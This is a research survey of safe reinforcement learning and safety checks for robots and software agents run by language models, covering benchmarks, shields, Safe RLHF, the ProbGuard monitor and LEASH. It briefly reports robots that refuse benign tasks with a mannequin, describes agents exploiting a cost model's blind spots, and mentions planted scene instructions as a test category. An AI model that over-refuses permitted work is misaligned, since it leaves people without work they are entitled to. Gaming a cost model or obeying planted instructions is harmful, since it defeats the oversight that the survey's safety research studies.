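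A tuning experiment by Ascari and colleagues seems to show the same pattern. They used a Lagrangian method to train three agents at each of several multiplier step sizes. At one cost limit, the average reward fell from 0.607 at the smallest step size to 0.405, 0.203 and 0 as the step size grew. The second and third averages are almost exactly two thirds and one third of the first, and the standard errors fit this pattern too. So apparently all three agents solved the task at the smallest step size, then two, one and none at the larger ones, and no agent had a reward near 0.405.

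Papers should report the result for each random seed, or at least the worst one, as well as the average. For a robot about to be deployed, however, the relevant test is of the specific policy it will use.

### From Safety Gym to CRAX

Researchers usually compare methods on shared sets of simulated tasks. OpenAI released Safety Gym in 2019, with robots that must reach or move things without hitting hazards. Safety Gymnasium, which took over its role in 2023 and added tasks such as running within a speed limit, is still widely used. For example, *SGPC* (2026) compares a new training method with others on eight Safety Gymnasium tasks, using five seeds and cost limits of 25, 15 and 5, all of which allow a violation in every run.

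Safety Gymnasium is slow, so training many agents takes a long time. *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, June 2026) introduced eight tasks, each at three levels of difficulty, that run entirely on a graphics processor. It simulates up to about a million steps per second, 25 to 180 times the peak speed of Safety Gymnasium on the same machine. The paper's whole evaluation took two weeks on one processor and would have taken nearly a year with the older software.

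| Task | What the agent must do | Levels 1, 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Move to targets past hazards | 12, 16 and 20 hazards |
| Circle | Circle a point without leaving an area | Shrinking area with 0, 1 and 2 hazards |
| Push | Push a block to a target past hazards | Target still, moving and moving faster |
| Velocity | Walk within a speed limit | 1.41, 1.06 and 0.71 m/s |
| Height | Move forward while staying low | Body's centre at most 1.30, 1.15 and 1.00 m high |
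| Lift | Walk on six legs with some held off the ground | 2, 3 and 4 legs held up |
| Pathway | Walk without stepping on hazards | Gaps of up to 6, 4 and 2 m between hazards |
| Reach | Move an arm to a target without touching hazards | 4, 7 and 10 hazards |

Tomilin and colleagues tested seven safe training methods and PPO, a standard algorithm that does not account for cost. They trained each agent for 500 million steps, using ten seeds for each combination of method, task and level. They counted a method as safe on a task if its average cost per run was below 25, and ranked the safe method with the highest reward first. P3O raises a penalty on cost while cost is above the limit. FOCOPS keeps each new policy close to the old one, as CPO does, but with simpler calculations.

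| Method | Safe at level 1 | Safe at level 2 | Safe at level 3 | Wins out of 24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, no limit | 25% | 12% | 0% | 2 |
| Fixed penalty | 88% | 38% | 25% | 1 |
| Lagrangian | 88% | 100% | 100% | 2 |
| PID Lagrangian | 100% | 50% | 88% | 1 |
| Sauté RL | 38% | 25% | 12% | 1 |
| P3O | 62% | 75% | 75% | 8 |
| FOCOPS | 75% | 88% | 88% | 6 |
| CRPO | 75% | 62% | 38% | 3 |

No method was best on every task. The ordinary Lagrangian method was safe on 23 of the 24 combinations of task and level but often earned little reward. On the hardest version of Goal, it earned a reward of 7 and P3O earned 56, both within the limit. P3O ranked first most often but exceeded the limit on more than a quarter of the combinations. FOCOPS did well at driving and reaching but barely learned some of the walking tasks.

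The strict cut-off affects these counts. On the easiest version of Goal, FOCOPS had the highest reward, 37.2, but its average cost of 25.1 was over the limit, so the Lagrangian method won with a reward of 34.3 and a cost of 24.9. The 0.2 difference in cost is too small to matter, since the typical margin of error on this task was about 5%. On the hardest version of Lift, five methods counted as safe with rewards of 0.1 or less, and P3O's reward of 0.1 counted as one of its eight wins. PPO reached a reward of 15.6 on the same task by ignoring the limit.

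A task tests safety only if an agent that ignores the safety limit would exceed it. PPO ignores the limit but stayed within it on the easiest versions of Height and Pathway, so those versions do not test safety. CRAX also measures safety only by average cost, so its results do not show how many runs included a violation.

Final results also don't show what happened during training. For four of the methods, Tomilin and colleagues calculated how far the average cost was above the limit at each point in training, counting 0 whenever it was below, and averaged the result. P3O learned fastest overall but had the largest excess on seven of the eight level 1 tasks. On Velocity, its average excess was more than the limit itself, which was 25, although its final policy was safe. The PID version of the Lagrangian method had a smaller excess than the ordinary one wherever either broke the limit, which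 is evidence that it reduces overshoot, its main purpose.

To find out how many seeds a comparison needs, they trained every method with 20 seeds on the level 1 tasks and measured the margin of error of the average score (half the width of its 95% confidence interval). The margin was about 90% of the average score with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five, and it shrank only slowly after that. With ten seeds it was about 5% on Goal and Circle but still around 30% on Push, Lift and Pathway. On two tasks, three seeds gave a narrower interval than 20 because the first three agents happened to do equally well. A narrow interval from three seeds is therefore weak evidence that a method is reliable.

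Tuning can matter as much as the choice of method. One general PPO setting limits how much the policy changes in each update. On Push, tightening it from 0.3 to 0.1 raised the rewards of P3O and both Lagrangian methods from 25–34 to about 81, well above FOCOPS's 50 in the same experiment. The main comparison used 0.3, so FOCOPS's win there may come from this setting. Sauté RL's poor safety record also depends on tuning. With a different discount for its cost budget, it met the limit on all three tasks in the tuning experiment, but its rewards on two of them were negative.

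The cost limit changes how much reward an agent can earn, which a benchmark with only one limit can miss. Tomilin and colleagues retrained the Lagrangian agents with cost limits of 15 and 35. The stricter limit reduced rewards by much more than the looser one raised them.

Learning from images remains largely unsolved. In the main tests, agents received exact measurements of their own motion and their surroundings. When four methods, including PPO, had to learn from small camera images instead, none learned anything useful on five of the eight tasks. On the other three, every method got less reward with a camera on the robot, and less still with an outside view of it. Staying within the cost limit was also harder. Even PPO failed on most tasks, so part of the difficulty is learning from images at all.

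Practising on easier levels first helped on the hardest versions of Pathway and Height but not on Goal. Starting from an agent trained without a limit helped only on Pathway. On Reach, most agents that started this way still broke the limit after safe training.

### Shields compared with constrained training

CRAX includes no shields, so direct comparisons of shields with constrained training come mostly from researchers testing their own shields. In Hamel-De le Court and colleagues' main tests, CPO and a Lagrangian method struggled with the strict limits, so the researchers compared both with the budget shield again at a looser limit of 0.5. On four of six tasks, neither method had settled on a policy after a million steps. On the other two, CPO found the best policy roughly within the limit, but much more slowly than the shielded agent, and the Lagrangian method still failed. These results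 come from only three training runs per method.

Goodall compared a shield with CPO and a Lagrangian version of PPO on ten tasks, with five training runs each. The shield uses a Gaussian process to predict the next states. It allows the agent's action if a simple backup controller could almost certainly return the system to a known safe region afterwards. Otherwise, the backup controller acts. The table shows the share of safe runs at the end of training, followed by the average reward, on five of the tasks.

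| Task | Shield | CPO | PPO-Lagrangian |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moving a cart without dropping its pole | 100%; 31 | 98%; 152 | 81%; 171 |
| Driving a weak car up a hill | 100%; 91 | 99.5%; −30 | 88%; 73 |
| Passing a badly placed obstacle | 100%; 23 | 94%; 15 | 0%; 34 |
| Driving within a speed limit | 100%; 23 | 97%; 23 | 0%; 23 |
| Hopper | 100%; 1,000 | 98%; 1,005 | 0%; 624 |

The shielded agents had some violations early in training, while the Gaussian process was still inaccurate, but none at the end of training on any of the ten tasks. CPO achieved this on two tasks and PPO-Lagrangian on one. On the cart task, however, the shielded agents received only a fifth of the reward that CPO's did. The shield also started with a backup controller and a region in which that controller was known to work, which gave it an advantage. The guarantee is weaker than these results. On Hopper, the shield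 allows a risk of 0.0001 at each of 1,000 steps, so the theorem guarantees only that at least 90% of runs are safe.

A newer shield needs less prior knowledge. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains one policy for the task and another only for safety. The shield lets the task policy act if the safety policy could then keep the remaining risk low enough. Otherwise, the safety policy takes over. The shield can use known transition probabilities, estimate them, or learn the risks directly from experience. In tests with ten seeds on grid worlds and similar small problems, RECREG reached the required safety probability in almost all cases. The exceptions were mainly larger problems, where the risks are harder to estimate. CPO and two Lagrangian methods met the requirement less reliably, and often got less reward when they did.

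This is stronger evidence for shields, because it does not depend entirely on giving the shield the true probabilities. But the main figures cover only the last 100 runs of training, so they leave out violations that happened while the shield was still learning.

Goodall and Belardinelli also compared RECREG with the budget shield, with both using the true probabilities. RECREG's agents earned more reward on all four tasks, such as 26 versus 19 in a grid world with bombs. Each shield fell slightly short of the required safety on one task, by about the measurement error. In theory, the budget shield allows the best policy within the risk limit, while RECREG's step-by-step limits may rule it out. But having to learn how to divide the risk seems to have reduced the reward of the budget shield's agents more than the stricter limits reduced that of RECREG's.

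## Robots and software agents run by language models

A large language model can serve as an agent's policy. It reads an instruction, looks at camera images or the contents of a screen, and chooses the next action, such as closing a robot's gripper or deleting a file. Such an agent has too many possible states to list, because each different image or arrangement of files is a separate state. Many hazards also depend on which objects are involved. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LEASH* that a robot arm can follow a collision-free path and still put a phone in water. A second model therefore has to recognise the unsafe states, and it also makes mistakes.

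According to the survey *Self-Improving Embodied Agents* (2026), a robot's mistakes are often irreversible, whereas people can usually undo a software agent's. But a software agent can also make an irreversible mistake, such as deleting the only copy of a folder to free disk space.

Success rates are a poor measure of such accidents. *SafeVLA-Bench* (2026) checked simulated robots for excessive force, disturbed objects and similar faults. Fifteen policies completed more than 90% of their tabletop tasks, yet 18% to 28% of their runs were unsafe.

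### Training under a learned cost

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a standard way to train chatbots. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their preferences, and the chatbot learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. *Safe RLHF* (Dai, Pan and colleagues, 2023) added a cost limit. Annotators ranked answers separately for helpfulness and harmlessness, and labelled each answer as safe or unsafe. A reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings, and a separate cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels. The cost model is trained to give harmful answers a positive cost and harmless ones a negative cost.

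In MDP terms, the prompt is the state and the whole answer is a single action, after which the run ends. Training maximises the average reward while a Lagrange multiplier, the adjustable weight on cost, pushes the average cost below a limit. Dai and colleagues first aimed to keep the cost of every answer at or below 0, but they found this hard to enforce and limited the average instead. Because costs can be negative, harmless answers can offset harmful ones. If nine answers cost −2 each and a harmful tenth costs 10, the average is −0.8, which is within a limit of 0 even though 10% of the answers are harmful.

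Dai and colleagues put a small chatbot, Alpaca-7B, through three rounds of this training. On their test prompts, the share of answers that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%. The chatbot's helpfulness rating from human comparisons rose by 364 Elo points, which corresponds to beating the original about 89% of the time. Seven fixed weights on cost gave worse trade-offs between helpfulness and harmlessness than the multiplier did. The researchers also added prompts in the later rounds to expose weaknesses, so the improvement wasn't due to the multiplier alone. The cost model distinguished safe answers from unsafe ones with 96% accuracy in the first round and about 85% in the other two.

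Later methods change the limit or how they enforce it. *Certifiable Safe RLHF* (2025) replaces the multiplier with a fixed penalty. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes HC-RLHF, which requires high confidence that the limit holds, and RAD, which constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The paper's own method leaves the model's weights unchanged and balances reward against cost as the model generates text. *Safe RLHF-V* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) extends constrained training to models that also take images, and reports gains of about 34% in both safety and helpfulness.

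### Constrained training for robots

A vision-language-action model turns camera images and a written instruction directly into robot movements. *SafeVLA* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) treats training such a model as a CMDP. According to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), the approach includes defining unsafe events, provoking them, assigning them costs and limiting each cost separately. In simulated tasks where a robot moves around and handles objects, this reduced the cost of violations by 84%, with slightly higher task success.

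*ShieldVLA* (Tayal and Nambi, 2026) removed the need to write a cost function for every hazard. A vision-language model scores each camera image on questions such as how close the nearest obstacle is and whether the robot is heading towards it. The program adds up the scores with fixed weights, then adjusts the scale using one label per run, which records whether anything unsafe happened. A neural network called a safety critic learns from these scores to estimate the worst danger ahead if the robot acts as safely as possible.

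If the critic rates the robot's intended action as safe, the training update only increases reward. Otherwise, the update only makes the action safer. The table gives the share of runs that reached the goal without a violation, followed by the average cost.

| Simulated task | No safety training | SafeVLA | ShieldVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheeled robot, cluttered room | 30%; 22.2 | 34%; 14.6 | 54%; 6.9 |
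| Home robot, reaching a place | 45%; 13.2 | 59%; 1.8 | 68%; 1.4 |
| Home robot, fetching an object | 15%; 14.1 | 34%; 9.0 | 49%; 5.5 |
| Arm reaching past an obstacle | 10%; 45.0 | 34%; 13.4 | 45%; 3.5 |

To test the switching rule separately, Tayal and Nambi kept the same critic but used it as an ordinary penalty. In the cluttered room, safe success fell from 54% to 33% and the average cost rose from 6.9 to 7.8, so the rule helps. However, they overstate the method's overall advantage when they report costs 57% lower than SafeVLA's on average, since the reductions in their five environments average about 47%. In the best result in the table, 32% of runs still failed, included a violation or did both, and they have not yet tested the method on a physical robot.

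*SafeDojo* (2026) trains robot policies inside a learned model that predicts the result of each action, and it limits how much unsafe behavior is allowed. Violations during this training hurt nobody, but the policies can learn to avoid only the dangers they encounter in the model's predictions.

*VLSA* (2025) argues that this kind of training treats safety as a soft objective. It instead proposes a layer that enforces explicit constraints while the robot acts, without retraining the policy.

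### Predicting violations from past runs

*ProbGuard* (Wang, Wei and colleagues, 2025; an earlier version was called Pro2Guard) monitors an agent with a small Markov model of its usual behaviour. In the paper's example, a household robot must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. The monitor's safety abstraction consists of three yes-or-no facts about each situation: whether the stove is on, whether the robot is in the kitchen, and whether the ten minutes are up.

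The program counts how often the agent moved from one combination of facts to another in past runs. When the agent was in the kitchen with the stove off, it turned the stove on in 31 of 184 recorded steps, or 17%. The program can add 1 to the count of every transition the designer considers possible, so that a transition missing from the records doesn't get a probability of zero. It then calculates the probability that the agent will enter an unsafe state from its current one. If this is too high, the monitor stops the agent or adds a warning to its prompt.

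This prediction assumes that the agent will behave as it usually does, whereas the minimum violation probability that many shields use assumes that it will act as safely as it can. The monitor may therefore intervene when the agent could still easily avoid the danger, and it doesn't check whether a safe way out remains.

Wang and colleagues tested the monitor on simulated household tasks with an agent run by GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024.

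| Response | Intervenes when predicted risk exceeds | Unsafe runs | Completed tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No monitor | – | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop | 0.7 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop | 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop | 0.3 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop | 0.1 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn | 0.1 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

Warnings gave better results on both measures than stopping the agent at a predicted risk of 0.5. But 14% of runs still ended badly, so a warning is not enough for a task in which an accident could injure someone.

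In a driving simulator, the monitor warned before every violation. With the threshold for intervening set at a predicted risk of 0.7, it raised no false alarms, but its warnings came between 0.01 and 15.84 seconds ahead, and 0.01 seconds is too short to be useful. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 gave earlier warnings in some scenarios but caused false alarms in 75% of the safe ones.

### Checking the task, each action and each irreversible step

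Zhu and colleagues built RoboRisk, a set of 92 simulated and 13 physical tasks for robot arms controlled by general-purpose models. It covers five kinds of difficulty:

- refusing a task that is dangerous in itself, such as putting a phone in water
- finding a safe way to do an acceptable task, such as carrying a drink around a laptop
- reacting to a sudden change, such as a cat jumping into the basket
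- ignoring instructions planted in the scene
- remembering an earlier fact, such as an allergy or a hot pan

LEASH, a safety system for robots controlled by a planning model, adds three checks. The first reviews the task before the robot starts, the second reviews each proposed action, and the third reviews any opening of the gripper or pouring, since a drop or spill may be irreversible. At each check, a fast model called Jev uses the current camera images to give a safety score from 0 to 1. LEASH allows a task or action with a score above 0.5, and a release or pour with a score above 0.3. If it rejects an action, the planning model must propose another or end the task. The planning model and the checks use the same 13 written safety rules, such as keeping electrical devices out of liquids.

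The table gives harm rates and safe success rates for six current models. Each simulated result comes from 276 runs, and each physical result comes from 13.

| Model | Setting | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated | 11% | 0% | 79% | 81% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Simulated | 18% | 1% | 72% | 79% |
| GPT-6 Luna | Simulated | 61% | 13% | 23% | 51% |
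| Gemini 4 Argon | Simulated | 9% | 6% | 75% | 80% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Physical | 15% | 0% | 69% | 85% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | Physical | 38% | 0% | 46% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Physical | 23% | 0% | 54% | 85% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Physical | 15% | 0% | 62% | 85% |
| Grok 4.7 | Physical | 77% | 38% | 23% | 54% |

Harm here includes near misses, such as carrying an open drink over a laptop without spilling it. Safe success includes correctly refusing a dangerous task, so it isn't a task completion rate. The 21 simulated tasks that require a safer route come closest to measuring completion. On these, GPT-6 Astra's completion rate rose from 57% to 60% with LEASH, and its harm rate fell from 32% to 0%. But on the memory tasks, where it had caused no harm without LEASH, its safe success fell from 67% to 49%.

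Thirteen runs without harm are weak evidence of safety. Even if the tasks were a random sample of what the robot will face, the runs would show with 95% confidence only that the risk of harm is below about 21%. The four models that caused no harm on the physical robot also failed the same two tasks, moving a cleaver around a person's hand and handing over a knife. They mostly refused to start, although the "person" was a mannequin. Refusing such tasks avoids harm but makes the robot useless for work beside people.

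The experiment doesn't show how much the checks themselves contribute, because the robots without LEASH never received the written rules. Zhu and colleagues' other results suggest that the rules matter most. When they replaced Jev with OpenAI's Decisions API, the task check blocked only 4 of 87 runs with a dangerous task. GPT-6 Astra refused the rest itself, so it still caused no harm on those tasks, compared with a harm rate of 11% without LEASH.

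Zhu and colleagues also report that the action check was at least 98% accurate, but they could calculate this only for actions it had approved. A careful planner proposes few dangerous actions, so nearly everything the check approves is safe, even if the check is poor at detecting danger. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, between 25 and 33 unsafe actions got through. The planner therefore has to be reliable too, but LEASH is still worth adding because it increases running time by less than 2% and costs about half a cent per run.

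### Which guarantees survive

Suppose the delivery robot uses a vision-language model to judge from a photograph whether the slope is wet. The model always recognises a dry slope but mistakes a wet one for dry 10% of the time. The best plan within the risk limit takes the short route on every dry run and 30% of wet ones, with a calculated fall probability of 0.05. Because of the model's mistakes, the robot actually takes the short route on 0.9 × 0.30 + 0.1 = 37% of wet runs, so it falls with probability 0.02 + 0.5 × 0.37 × 0.20 = 0.057.

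An engineer who knows the miss rate can correct the plan. If the robot takes the short route on only 22% of the runs it recognises as wet, it again takes that route on 0.9 × 0.22 + 0.1 ≈ 30% of all wet runs, and the fall probability returns to 0.05. But the miss rate is an estimate. After 10 misses in 100 test photographs, its 95% confidence interval extends to about 18%, and that interval applies only to photographs like those in the test.

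More generally, the violation probability is at most δ + m, where δ is the violation probability when the agent recognises every state correctly and m is the probability that a run contains at least one recognition error. Until the first error, the agent behaves exactly as in the small model, so unsafe runs without an error have a total probability of at most δ. Runs with an error have a total probability of m. For the delivery robot, m is 0.5 × 0.10 = 0.05 and the bound is 0.10. In longer tasks, m soon becomes the larger term. With an error rate of 0.001 at each of 100 steps, m can be as high as 0.1, twice the delivery robot's risk limit.

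ProbGuard's theorem covers only the error from having a limited number of past runs. Wang and colleagues calculate that, for household tasks, they would need between 530 and 100,000 runs to be 95% confident that the predicted probability is within 0.1 of the true one, but they used 30. They also state that the theorem doesn't cover error from a poor choice of facts to track. The counts from past runs describe the agent without a monitor, so they may no longer apply once warnings change its behaviour. They may also no longer apply once the agent uses a new version of the language model.

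Constrained training can also teach an agent to exploit the cost model's mistakes. Suppose a robot can save time by dragging a vase or by carrying it upside down, and the cost model detects only the dragging. Training then discourages only the dragging, so the cost model may miss a larger share of the harm after training than before. Engineers should therefore measure the miss rate again on the trained agent, with people judging the outcomes.

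The most dependable limits don't require a model to interpret the scene. A motor controller can cap the speed and force of a robot arm regardless of what the language model proposes, and an operating system can deny a software agent permission to delete files. Such limits can't stop the arm from putting a phone in water, but they hold even when the language model and its checks are both wrong about the situation.
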